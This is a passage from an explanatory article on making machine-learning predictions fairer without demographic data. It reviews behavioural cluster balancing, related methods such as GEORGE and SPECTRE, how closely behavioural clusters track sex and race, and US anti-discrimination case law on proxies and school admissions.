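|---|---|---|
| Stopped watching the videos | 20 students, 16 failed | None |
| Watched the videos but skipped the quizzes | 20 students, 4 failed | 10 students, 8 failed |
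| Watched the videos and took the quizzes | 40 students, none failed | 10 students, none failed |

A simple model could use only video and quiz records, and flag a student as at risk if more than half of past students with the same record failed. It would flag students who stopped watching the videos but not those who only skipped the quizzes, because 12 of those 30 students (40%) failed. Its false negative rate, the share of failing students it misses, would be 20% in the regular cluster and 100% in the last-minute cluster.

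If the developer now includes each last-minute student four times, both clusters have 80 examples. Among those who only skipped the quizzes, the training data contain 36 failures in 60 examples, or 60%, so the model flags them too and misses nobody who failed. But false alarms rise from 4 to 22 among the 72 students who passed.

The effect on women and men depends on who was in the small cluster. Suppose 14 of the 28 failing students were women, and the first model missed 12 of the 28, eight of them women. It therefore missed 57% of failing women and 29% of failing men, and the copying closed this gap even though the developer never knew anyone's sex. If the 12 had been six women and six men, the first model would have missed the same share of each sex.

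Copying changed the result only because the model could not distinguish the two clusters. A model that also had data on when students worked would have learned that 8 of the 10 last-minute students who skipped the quizzes failed. With four copies of each student, that becomes 32 of 40, still 80%. Behavioural balancing therefore helps most when a model has too little data or flexibility to learn how a small cluster differs.

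### Demographics as a stand-in for behaviour

*Fair class balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) proposed the forerunner of this method, which aims to improve fairness without any information about protected attributes. Ordinary class balancing evens out the outcomes in the training data, for example by adding defaults until they are as common as repayments. Yan and colleagues found that common versions of it can make a model less fair. Their own method uses clusters to decide which examples to add, and it creates new examples that lie between similar existing ones instead of only copying them.

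Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, extended this to records of behaviour over time, and gave a reason it might work better than balancing by sex or race. A model that identifies struggling students learns from what students do. If giving extra weight to women makes it more accurate for women, this is presumably because some women study in ways that are rare in the data, and the model learns more from those habits when they carry extra weight. On this view, sex is only a noisy stand-in for study habits, because many women study as most men do and some men have the rare habits, so a developer might as well balance the data by habit directly.

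This reverses the usual legal view, which treats behaviour as the proxy and the protected attribute as what matters. The argument is plausible when a model makes mistakes because some behaviour is unfamiliar to it. It doesn't apply when the model is trained to predict the wrong thing, as the hospital model was when it predicted cost instead of need, because extra copies of a rare kind of patient would still be labelled with cost.

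### Two tests on students

Cock and colleagues tested the method on two models. One predicted which students would fail a compulsory linear algebra course at a European university, using 191 students' activity on the course website. For each week, it used 82 measurements of behaviour such as effort, regularity and keeping up with the schedule. An earlier study had sorted the students into five clusters, each containing between 15% and 26% of them. For example, students in one cluster worked steadily and on time, while those in another did little work, and did it irregularly and late.

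The other model used 264 pupils' moves in TugLet, a science game for middle schools, to predict who would do badly in a test afterwards. Players work out the strength of large, medium and small figures by staging tugs-of-war, then predict the winners of new contests. The six clusters also came from an earlier study. The largest, with 34% of players, skipped the experiments and guessed, while the smallest, with about 4%, experimented slowly and without a system.

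The researchers judged fairness by gaps in the false negative rate, because overlooking a struggling student is worse than offering unnecessary help. They compared balancing by cluster with balancing by combinations of attributes. In the course they combined sex with the country where students had finished school. In the game they combined sex, school and whether the pupil needed help.

| Gap in false negative rate | Before balancing | Balanced by cluster | Balanced by combined attributes |
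|---|---|---|---|
| Course, by sex | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Course, by country | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Game, by sex | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Game, by school | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Balancing by clusters did about as well as balancing by combined attributes on sex, but clearly worse on country and school. Overall accuracy rose in the course and did not fall significantly in the game. Balancing by one attribute was riskier. In the course, balancing by sex alone cut the gap by sex to 0.07 but widened the gap by country from 0.16 to 0.26.

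The game also provides some support for the theory. Its players were split almost evenly by sex and by school, yet the original model missed 70% of struggling boys and 53% of struggling girls. Since boys were not underrepresented, the gap may instead come from having too few examples of how some boys play.

### How strong is the evidence?

These gaps are based on very few people. If 42% of the 191 students failed the course, that is about 80 students, perhaps 28 of them women. A gap of 0.13 amounts to about four women. It is also only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The gaps in the game are about two standard errors, the threshold many courts use.

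The researchers split each data set into ten parts, or folds, and tested the model on each fold after training it on the other nine. Across folds, the original false negative rates had standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.38. The largest standard deviation was for women in the course, whose average false negative rate was 0.56. Each fold had perhaps three women who failed, so missing one more or one fewer of them would change the fold's rate by a third.

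The way Cock and colleagues chose which results to report probably also makes copying look more effective than it is. They tried up to five ways of copying and reported the one that left the smallest average gap by sex and by country or school, unless it missed too many students overall. One way raises every cluster to the size of the next largest, so that clusters of 15, 7 and 3 become 15, 15 and 7. Another raises small clusters to the size of the largest. If copying had no real effect and each of five versions had an even, independent chance of narrowing the gap by luck, at least one would do so 97% of the time.

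Choosing the version this way also requires labels for sex and country, which the clustering did not use. A school without these labels would have to choose a version without knowing which gaps it left, and the experiment does not show how well an arbitrary choice would do.

Some of the improvement may come from adding failing students to the training data rather than from representing rare behaviour. The two smallest clusters in the course contained students with poor time management. Copying these students' records probably adds more failures, which makes the model more likely to flag any student. In a separate test, the researchers ignored clusters and demographics and balanced only the numbers of passing and failing students. This cut the gap by country from 0.16 to 0.08, slightly more than balancing by cluster did, but it did not narrow the gap by sex.

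Balancing by cluster had mixed effects on false positives, the students flagged unnecessarily. In the course, it narrowed the gap in false positives between countries from 0.05 to 0.01 but significantly widened the gap between women and men, even though it made them almost equally likely to be missed. In the game, the gap in false positives between schools fell from 0.06 to 0.02, while the gap between women and men rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.02.

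The paper's figures also conflict with each other. It gives the share of students who needed help in the course as 42% in one place and 58% in another, and the share who needed help in the game as 47% and 53%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so someone may have swapped passes and failures. It also reports that 58% of the struggling players came from one school, then gives a breakdown in which that school has 39%. These may be writing errors, but they make it harder to work out how the copying changed the balance of passes and failures.

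Cock and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on finding meaningful clusters, and that without demographic labels nobody can confirm it has reduced bias against a particular group. They still think it is probably better than doing nothing. That is a reasonable guess for their two data sets, but an outside test of Yan and colleagues' version suggests it isn't always true.

### A test on income and rearrest

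Zhao, Dai and colleagues (*Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, 2021) ran Yan and colleagues' code on data that included sex or race. They hid these attributes from the methods and used them only to check the results. They also tested adversarially reweighted learning, which comes from Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, 2020). In this method, a second model looks for kinds of people the first model often gets wrong and gives them more weight in training.

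The table gives results for two well-known data sets. The 1994 census data is used to predict who earned over $50,000, and COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, is used to predict who will reoffend. "Detection gap" is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly identifies actual high earners or reoffenders, which is closely related to the gap in false negatives. "Prediction gap" is the difference in how often it predicts high earnings or reoffending across all members of each group.

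| | Accuracy | Detection gap | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, by sex** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 4.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Balancing by cluster | 56.0% | 14.1 points | 12.0 points |
| Adversarial reweighting | 86.1% | 3.4 points | 14.1 points |
| **Reoffending, by race** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 68.1% | 24.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Balancing by cluster | 60.1% | 20.3 points | 15.1 points |
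| Adversarial reweighting | 67.2% | 19.7 points | 28.6 points |

On the income data, balancing by cluster tripled the detection gap between the sexes and made the model much less accurate. About three-quarters of the people in those data earned less than $50,000, so a model that always predicted a low income would have been right more often than the balanced model. On the criminal records, balancing narrowed both racial gaps a little but also reduced accuracy. On a third data set, of law students, the results varied too much between runs to show any improvement.

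Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and tested the other methods with a different kind of model, so the collapse in accuracy may partly reflect a poor match between Yan and colleagues' code and the data. But Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the weak results is sound. Clusters follow whatever differences are largest in the data, so a developer worried about sex bias may get clusters that follow race, or neither race nor sex.

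The racial gap in COMPAS may also have little to do with rare behaviour. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, trained a simple model on COMPAS records without race and sorted its predictions by confidence. The racial gaps in its error rates were at most 13 percentage points for predictions below 60% confidence, but 35 to 37 points for those above 80%. If the gaps arose because the model predicts poorly for unusual people, they should be largest where its confidence is lowest. Ni and colleagues suspect that the recorded outcomes are biased, so the model learns the bias from its easiest and most typical cases. If so, adding copies of unusual people's records would not correct it.

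### Missing people or missing behaviour

In *Investigation of behavioral Differences* (2024), Cock, Saltini and colleagues, the Swiss-led group behind the 2023 experiments, examined whether bias comes from having too few people from a demographic group or too few examples of the behaviour the model needs to learn from. They used a larger set of 1,746 TugLet players from two countries, one of which supplied only 27% of the players. They also used records from 254 vocational students who ran a simulated chemistry experiment, 30% of whom came from the smaller of two language regions.

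If a shortage of people caused the bias, both models should have served the smaller group worse. The chemistry model treated the two regions about equally. The game model's F1 score, which combines missed students and false alarms, was more than 0.1 higher for the smaller country. But its false negative rate, the measure used in 2023, was better for the larger country, so which group the model favoured depends on which mistakes are counted.

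The researchers then looked for sequences of moves that were more common in one country than in the other among players with the same level of understanding. They found 13 typical of the smaller country and none typical of the larger one. The model had learned this difference. In one of its inner layers, 15 of 16 values differed between equally able players from the two countries. Among players from the larger country, none differed between those who needed help and those who did not. At that stage, the model was separating players by country better than by ability.

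The researchers call this "signal bias", meaning that the model learns mainly from the group whose behaviour is more distinctive, whatever its size. They conclude that bias comes mainly from behaviour missing from the training data, though they note that behaviour and demographics are closely connected. Their evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, because they compared two existing models and did not change the mix of behaviour to see whether the bias changed.

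If they are right, cluster size is a poor guide to which examples need more weight. A small cluster might contain only the distinctive players the model already relies on too much, and duplicating their examples would make the problem worse. The researchers warn of this themselves, and suggest clustering strong and weak students separately within each demographic group, then balancing according to how clearly the behaviour separates strong from weak. They had not tested this method, and it would require the demographic labels that behavioural balancing is supposed to do without.

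### Finding hidden subclasses

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses clusters differently. It addresses cases such as a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant and is accurate overall, but keeps missing one rare malignant type that nobody has labelled separately.

The developer first trains an ordinary model and records the values in its last inner layer for each example. These values represent the features of the example that the model learned to use for the task. The developer then clusters the examples by these values within each outcome, so that malignant and benign lesions are in separate clusters. Finally, the developer trains a new model to minimise the average error in whichever cluster has the highest, rather than the average error over all examples.

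Clustering on the model's own values has some chance of separating groups on which the model performs very differently. If two kinds of lesion produce identical values, the model must treat them identically, so if it does much worse on one, their values must differ somewhere. Sohoni and colleagues also found that standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so they split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the spurious ones. Behavioural balancing may have the same problem, since the TugLet clusters came from k-means and the small ones matter most.

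On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate for the worst subclass by an average of 23%, compared with 50% for a similar method that was given the true subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, GEORGE gets close to the best possible result for the worst subclass. The proof assumes that each subclass has its own bell-shaped distribution in the space where the algorithm does the clustering. This may be true of a rare type of lesion, but there is no particular reason to expect it of women who fail a course or Black borrowers who repay. The theorem therefore covers a legally protected group only if the group's data happen to be distributed this way.

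### Training for any large enough group

Another approach does not require guessing the groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer can limit the error of every group above a certain size, and traces the approach to Hashimoto and colleagues (2018). Suppose a model has been trained on 1,000 people, and every group of interest contains at least 200 of them. The average error of any such group cannot exceed the average error of the 200 people for whom the model does worst. Training that reduces the error of those 200 therefore lowers the limit for every such group, including those defined by race or sex.

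The developer needs to know only the size of the smallest group, which a survey can estimate without revealing much about any one person. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they toss again and answer "female" or "male" according to the second toss. If 40% answer "female", the true share is about 30%.

Unlike behavioural balancing, this approach guarantees a maximum error rate for legally protected groups that are large enough, but the guarantee is often weak. If the model is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 people, all 150 could belong to one group of 200, giving that group an error rate of 75%. To guarantee an error rate of 25% or less for any group of that size, the model could make only 50 mistakes. In the algebra course, the original model missed about half of the failing students, so the guarantee would not rule out that it missed every failing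 woman.

The promise is also about accuracy, whereas disparate impact is about outcomes. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B would repay their loans, a lender that approved exactly those people would make no errors but would have an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. Li and colleagues say that their kind of fairness is distinct from disparate impact. The two can move in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues tested Lahoti and colleagues' method, which also aims to help whoever the model serves worst, it narrowed the detection gap in both data sets but widened the prediction gap, which by race grew from 17.1 to 28.6 points.

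### Guarantees that name a group

Zhao and colleagues' own method is more closely tied to a legally protected group. The developer picks variables thought to correlate with, say, sex, and training penalises any correlation between those variables and the predictions. They prove that this limits the correlation between sex and the predictions. If a variable's correlation with sex is ρ, and training removes all correlation between the variable and the predictions, the correlation between sex and the predictions can be at most √(1 − ρ²).

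In practice that limit is loose. In the census data, family relationship has a correlation of 0.58 with sex, so the predictions could still have a correlation of up to 0.81 with sex. Even if family relationship had a correlation of 0.9 with sex, the limit for the predictions would be 0.44. The method did better in the tests than its theorem guarantees. It cut the prediction gap by sex from 8.9 to 6.6 points, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.2%.

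The more recent *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) describes an algorithm with a stronger-sounding guarantee. The algorithm divides people into groups and trains a separate model for each, aiming to ensure that no group would get more accurate predictions from one model shared by everybody or from another group's model. The guarantee applies to the groups the algorithm finds, and not to men and women separately. Suppose one of these groups contains 80 men and 20 women, and its model corrects ten of the shared model's mistakes about the men but makes five new ones about the women. Predictions for the group as a whole are more accurate than the shared model's, so the guarantee holds, even though predictions for the women are less accurate.

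In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier worst-case methods concentrate too much on outliers, and that resampling by cluster is not guaranteed to work on new people. Their method, SPECTRE, trains a model against the worst population that still resembles the training data. It limits how far the averages of certain features may move, so this population cannot consist only of outliers. Unlike Cock and colleagues, they choose the settings without demographic labels.

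SPECTRE was tested on predicting employment and income from census data for 20 US states. It gave the highest average accuracy for the worst-off racial group, and its results varied least between states, even compared with methods that were given everyone's race. This is much broader evidence than the two student data sets provide.

SPECTRE can also calculate upper and lower limits on the error rate for a specific group, such as Black women. This requires demographic labels for part of the training data, and the limits hold only if the real population is one of those the method allowed for. Without any demographic labels, the developer gets limits only for the population as a whole.

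No method of this kind can help a group whose outcomes the data do not predict. On COMPAS, the best version of SPECTRE reached 59.0% accuracy for the worst-off racial group, while logistic regression, a standard simple model, reached 59.5%. Barrainkua and colleagues found that their type of model did badly for most racial groups even when they trained it on one group alone, so giving a group more weight could not help much.

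On 1,000 German credit records, SPECTRE raised accuracy for the worst-off group by sex and marital status from 55% under logistic regression to between 61% and 63%, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between groups in how often the model predicted good credit. That gap was 21 percentage points under logistic regression and between 18 and 23 points under the different versions of SPECTRE.

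## How closely do behavioural clusters follow demographic groups?

Whether behavioural balancing narrows a gap between women and men depends partly on who is in the small clusters. The link between clusters and traits such as sex or race varies greatly with the behaviour involved. There was almost no link in one tweet-labelling dataset, but Facebook's software reproduced an almost all-female audience without using anyone's sex as an input.

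### Labels and opinions

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) clustered 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They based the clusters on how often each person answered "sexist", how often the person agreed with the majority, and how evenly the person's answers were split. This produced three clusters: 75 people who called 22% of tweets sexist on average, 224 who called 44% sexist, and 49 who called 64% sexist. Cluster membership had no statistically significant link to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

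The researchers measured the strength of each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The strongest link was with ethnicity, at 0.13, and the links with gender and age were below 0.07. In the two-district city, the link between district and group would score 0.6. A score of 0.07 would result if half the labellers formed a cluster that was 53.5% women and the other half formed one that was 46.5% women.

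These clusters capture little more than how often someone labels a tweet sexist and how often they agree with the majority, because the third feature follows from the first. Women and men could disagree about which tweets are sexist and still end up in the same clusters. Each team of six people also labelled its own set of about 57 tweets, so some people may have high rates only because they saw more sexist tweets.

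Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *You Are What You Annotate*. They grouped people into five clusters by how positive or negative they rated texts, and found that the typical demographic features varied from cluster to cluster. This is some evidence of a link, but a feature can be typical of a cluster even if cluster membership doesn't predict it well.

Political and social opinions follow demographic lines more clearly. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, condensed 18,339 Americans' answers to polls totalling 1,476 questions into 16 numbers per person, then used k-means to form six clusters. Every cluster mixed demographic groups, but in different proportions. Two clusters leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. Black and Hispanic people predominated in one cluster, and white people in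 the other five. Postgraduates were most common in two clusters, and people who had only finished high school were most common in another two.

The researchers also had language models predict people's answers from either the average position of a person's cluster or that of a demographic group the person belonged to. Predictions based on the six clusters were two to three percentage points more accurate than those based on race, but less than two points more accurate than those based on political party. For predicting opinions, then, the clusters were about as useful as party. Predictions based on each person's own position were much more accurate than any of these, at 60% to 62%.

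The poll and tweet results may differ largely because of the features chosen. The polls asked about race, immigration and guns, which divide Americans along demographic lines, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues reduced each person to a few rates. Clusters of borrowers based on how often they check their balance could likewise overlap with race much more or much less than clusters based on where they shop.

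### Facebook's audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. After a lawsuit by housing groups, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to offer a restricted version for housing, job and credit advertisements. This version, Special Ad Audiences, matched people by their online behaviour and could not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

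Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the ordinary and restricted versions of the tool with lists of 10,000 voters whose sex, age or race they knew from public records. They had each version build an audience from a list of women, then ran the same advertisement to both audiences. Women made up 96.1% of those who saw it through the ordinary version and 91.2% through the restricted one. With a list of men, over 95% of the people the restricted version reached were men. It reproduced skews in age almost as closely.

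Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers checked how many people from two large lists of North Carolina voters were in each audience. The restricted audience built from Black voters contained about 62% of the reachable people on the Black list and 12% of those on the white list. The restricted audience built from white voters contained 36% of the white list and 10% of the Black list. Most members of these audiences were on neither list, so their race is unknown. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 samples of each race, the restricted tool's audiences were only slightly less skewed than the ordinary tool's.

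An employer could produce such a skew without meaning to. The researchers used the email addresses of Facebook employees to build a restricted audience, then showed it a general job ad. The people who saw the ad were 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans.

These audiences were built from an advertiser's list, whereas k-means forms the clusters in behavioural balancing without one. A list of women leads the software towards whatever behaviour distinguishes women. The Facebook tests therefore show how much online behaviour can reveal about a group, but not that an algorithm without such a list would divide people the same way.

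### Google's browsing cohorts

In 2021 Google tested FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts), which was closer to ordinary clustering. It grouped Chrome users into cohorts of at least 2,000 by the websites they had visited in the past week. Advertisers would see a cohort's number instead of tracking each person. Google checked whether any of the 33,872 cohorts visited a sensitive type of site, such as medical or religious sites, at a rate more than ten percentage points above the general population's. It blocked the 2.3% of cohorts that did, but published no such check for race or income. In early 2022 it dropped FLoC in favour of another system, Topics.

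Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, rebuilt Google's cohort algorithm and ran it on a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 US devices whose owners had reported their race and household income. Racial and income groups differed significantly in how often they visited the most popular sites. Yet when the researchers applied Google's test to race and income, cohorts over-represented a group no more often than they would have under random assignment.

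Berke and Calacci offer three possible explanations. The differences in browsing may be too small to shape the cohorts, the algorithm may cluster people by interests unrelated to race and income, or it may cluster badly. The test could also have missed a weak link, because their data set was much smaller than Google's and they had to use cohorts with a minimum of 30 devices. In a population that is 13% Black, chance alone makes the Black share of a cohort of 30 vary by about six percentage points. If real differences between cohorts typically added two points of variation, the total would rise only to about 6.5 points.

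Google's ten-point threshold is also loose. A cohort that was 22% Black would pass in that population, even though membership nearly doubles the odds that a person is Black.

### A cluster under the proxy test

Sharma's proxy test flags a variable if one of its values multiplies the odds of group membership by at least B, and it also works for clusters. Suppose 35 of the 100 students in a course are women, and a cluster contains ten women and ten men. The odds that a student is a woman are 35 to 65 in the course and even in the cluster, which is about 1.9 times as high. At B = 19, the test would flag the cluster only if it were at least 91% women. If half of Facebook's users are women, even its audience built from a list of women would pass, because that audience was 91.2% female, which multiplies the odds by only about 10.

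The figure of 1.9 is also how many times as likely women are as men to belong to the cluster, which contains ten of the 35 women (29%) and ten of the 65 men (15%). If the college offered tutoring to exactly these 20 students, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.54. Whenever a decision follows a cluster exactly, the ratio is one divided by the multiplier, so any multiplier above 1.25 breaks the four-fifths rule. With a proxy test set at 19, a cluster with a multiplier between 1.25 and 19 is too weak to count as a proxy but strong enough to produce a large disparity.

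This cluster would also pass other proxy tests. It carries about 0.02 bits of information about sex, well below the 0.1-bit ceiling Swisher suggests for a model's output. Datta and colleagues propose searching inside the finished model for proxy use, but that search would not find the cluster, because the developer used it only to decide which training examples to copy.

Copying those examples can still change outcomes for women and men. In the last section's invented course, copying the last-minute students let the model identify all 28 students who failed. Suppose ten of those 28 were women, as were five of the 12 whom the first model missed, and four of those five were in the last-minute cluster. The first model then missed 50% of failing women and 39% of failing men. Copying removed this 11-point gap, even though only half of the last-minute cluster were women.

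The change also affected students outside the cluster. Of the 30 students whom only the second model flagged, 20 were regular students who had skipped the quizzes. A developer therefore cannot predict who will gain or lose when a small cluster is given more weight just by measuring who is in it.

### Choosing groups by the cause of the errors

Even perfect demographic labels may be the wrong basis for balancing data. Researchers found that a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex, and balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and heart monitor wires. The model had treated these as signs of disease, and they appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test images by these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

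*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) builds controlled versions of this problem from handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the researchers chose training images that made pacemakers a misleading shortcut. In those images, 95% of patients of one sex had both a pacemaker and fluid or had neither, compared with 80% of the other sex. In the test images, pacemakers and fluid were unrelated.

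A model trained in the ordinary way learned the shortcut. On images like those in its training data, its accuracy differed by 11.6 percentage points between the sexes, which would lead most developers to balance by sex. The researchers tried grouping by sex and in many other ways, using two methods that reweight examples and two that alter the model. They trained 306 models in all. Grouping by sex, or by the equivalent trait in the other data sets, lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

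The table gives average results for the two reweighting methods, which are the most similar to behavioural balancing. The "trait" is the attribute across which the gap appeared, such as sex in the X-rays.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Trait | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
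| Shortcut and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, correct answer and trait | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The small differences in the table could be noise, since the gaps varied by several points between runs, but the seven to nine point rise in accuracy is well beyond that variation. Balancing by sex failed because adding copies of every woman's X-ray leaves pacemakers just as strongly linked to disease among women. Balancing by pacemaker alone failed because it does not change the share of pacemaker patients who are sick. To break the link, the developer has to give extra weight to sick patients without pacemakers and healthy patients with them, which requires groups that also separate the sick from the healthy.

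That is a problem for the usual form of behavioural balancing, which clusters people without looking at their outcomes. If a model relies on such a shortcut, copying a whole cluster leaves the shortcut intact within it. GEORGE clusters examples separately within each outcome, so it is more likely to find the cases that contradict the shortcut.

Reweighting can help even when the groups only roughly match the cause of the errors. Alloula and colleagues started with the best simple grouping, which sorts examples by shortcut and correct answer, and deliberately gave some examples the wrong group label. The reweighting methods began to lose accuracy once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but they still beat ordinary training with half of them scrambled. Splitting useful groups more finely did no harm. Random groups generally made the models worse, so a developer who has no reason to think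 the clusters reflect the cause of the errors may do better not to reweight the data.

These experiments tested only shortcuts that the researchers had planted. They did not test behaviour that is too rare for a model to learn, which is the main problem behavioural balancing addresses. When behaviour is that rare, its cluster may be the right group to copy, even if outcomes are ignored, as in the invented course.

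### How balancing can widen a gap

Balancing can also fail because the people a model treats badly are in a large cluster. Suppose a lender clusters 100 past borrowers by the pattern of payments into their accounts.

| | Regular income (80 people) | Irregular income (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 50 people, all repaid | 10 people, all repaid |
| Short credit history | 10 people, 3 repaid | 10 people, 7 repaid |
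| No credit history | 20 people, 10 repaid | None |

The lender's model uses only credit history and approves applicants if at least 60% of past borrowers with the same history repaid. It approves people with a long history and rejects those with a short one or none, because only 50% of borrowers in each of those two groups repaid. Of the 80 people who repaid, 40 were women and 40 were men. The model would have wrongly rejected 12 of the women (30%), nine with no credit history and three with a short one. It would have wrongly rejected eight of the men (20%), one with no history and seven with a short one.

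The lender now includes each person with irregular income four times, so that both clusters have 80 examples. Among people with a short credit history, 31 of 50 examples (62%) now show repayment, and the model approves them. Nobody with irregular income lacked a credit history, so the repayment rate among people with no credit history stays at 50% and the model still rejects them. Wrongful rejections fall for both sexes, to nine of the 40 women (22.5%) and one of the 40 men (2.5%), but the gap between them doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

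With different numbers, some women could have ended up worse off. If the people with irregular income and a short history had mostly defaulted, copying their records could have pulled a previously approved category below 60% and led the model to deny loans to creditworthy women with regular incomes.

A lender with no record of sex would see only that the model was still right about 80 of the 100 borrowers and that wrongful rejections had fallen from 20 to 10.

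## Can balancing by cluster itself be unlawful discrimination?

If the lender in that example had kept records of sex, it could have seen the wider gap and chosen different clusters to help women. A man the new model rejected might then have sued. US law on proxies applies whichever group the decision-maker wants to favour. Fagan gives the example of an admissions committee that ignores race. It can try to make its classes more diverse by favouring certain ZIP codes and high schools, or try to keep out East Asian students by marking down applicants who combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering.

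### Firefighters and college applicants

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) began when New Haven, Connecticut, tested its firefighters for promotion. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, an adverse impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Under Title VII, an employer may take a race-based step like this to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides the statistical gap, New Haven needed good evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less disparity.

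The Court added that an employer may consider race before giving a test, when designing it to be fair to everyone. In New Haven, the firefighters had spent months studying for an exam before the city discarded the results. A developer who rebalances training data before anyone applies is more like an employer designing a test, while one who scores the applicants, dislikes the racial pattern, and retrains the model before sending out decisions is more like New Haven.

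In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. It warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but let them consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected her life. In Fagan's example, a university may credit a Native American applicant with the courage she showed in overcoming discrimination, but may not assume that all Native Americans are courageous. The Court did not decide whether a university may choose a race-neutral criterion, such as parental income, partly to admit more Black students.

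### *Coalition for TJ*

Disputes over selective public schools have since raised that question. In 2019 the students at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Virginia, among the highest-ranked public schools in the country, were 71.5% Asian American and 19.5% white, and in 2020 it admitted ten or fewer Black students. The school board then dropped the school's entrance tests and $100 application fee, and reserved places for the best students at each middle school in the area. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A group founded by Asian American parents sued, and a trial judge found that the board had acted to change the school's racial make-up at the expense of Asian Americans.

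The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). Asian Americans had made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so the majority found no disparate impact on them. It also held that the parents could not prove discriminatory intent. Advancing Justice – AAJC, a civil rights group that sided with the school board, highlights the majority's observation that low-income Asian American students received far more offers than in earlier years.

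The parents appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024). Justice Samuel Alito dissented, calling the appeals court's understanding of the law "patently incorrect and dangerous". He argued that it lets officials discriminate against any group that continues to do better than the others.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case from Montgomery County, Maryland. The county has four selective "magnet" programmes for middle-school pupils. In 2017, after consultants reported that Black and Hispanic pupils were under-represented, it began to compare test scores only among pupils from schools with similar levels of poverty, and to consider whether a child already had academic peers at the local school. At one of the science programmes, the Asian American share of offers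 fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by the Association for Education Fairness, a parents' group.

During the pandemic, the county replaced that system with a lottery, which it still uses. A child enters the lottery by scoring at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. The parents say children at the richest schools needed a maths score at the district's 93rd percentile to qualify for the science programmes, while children at the poorest needed only the 60th. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the richer schools.

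The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) attributes the lottery to Covid, which made the old in-person exam impractical. The board also points out that the Asian American share fell at two of the programmes but rose at the other two, and that every child who qualifies gets advanced teaching somewhere. The lower courts dismissed the suit. The Fourth Circuit did so solely because the parents had not alleged enough harm to Asian Americans as a group, and did not consider why the county adopted the lottery.

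Other appeals courts treat such claims differently. In New York, the Second Circuit let a claim of intentional discrimination continue even though the number of Asian American pupils admitted rose in some years under the challenged policy. The policy had shut some Asian American pupils out of a fifth of the places. The Third Circuit agreed in 2026 that figures for the whole group are only one way to prove harm. But parents in Boston lost their case even though a trial judge had found racial animus in three of the seven committee members who chose the policy.

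In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that their group suffered a disparate impact "relative to its share of the applicant pool", which is a narrower question than the parents asked. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December and the board's on 19 January 2027. ABC News expects oral argument in the coming months (*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). A ruling for the parents could revive their lawsuit, but they would still have to prove that the county acted for a racial reason.

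### What each answer would mean for a developer

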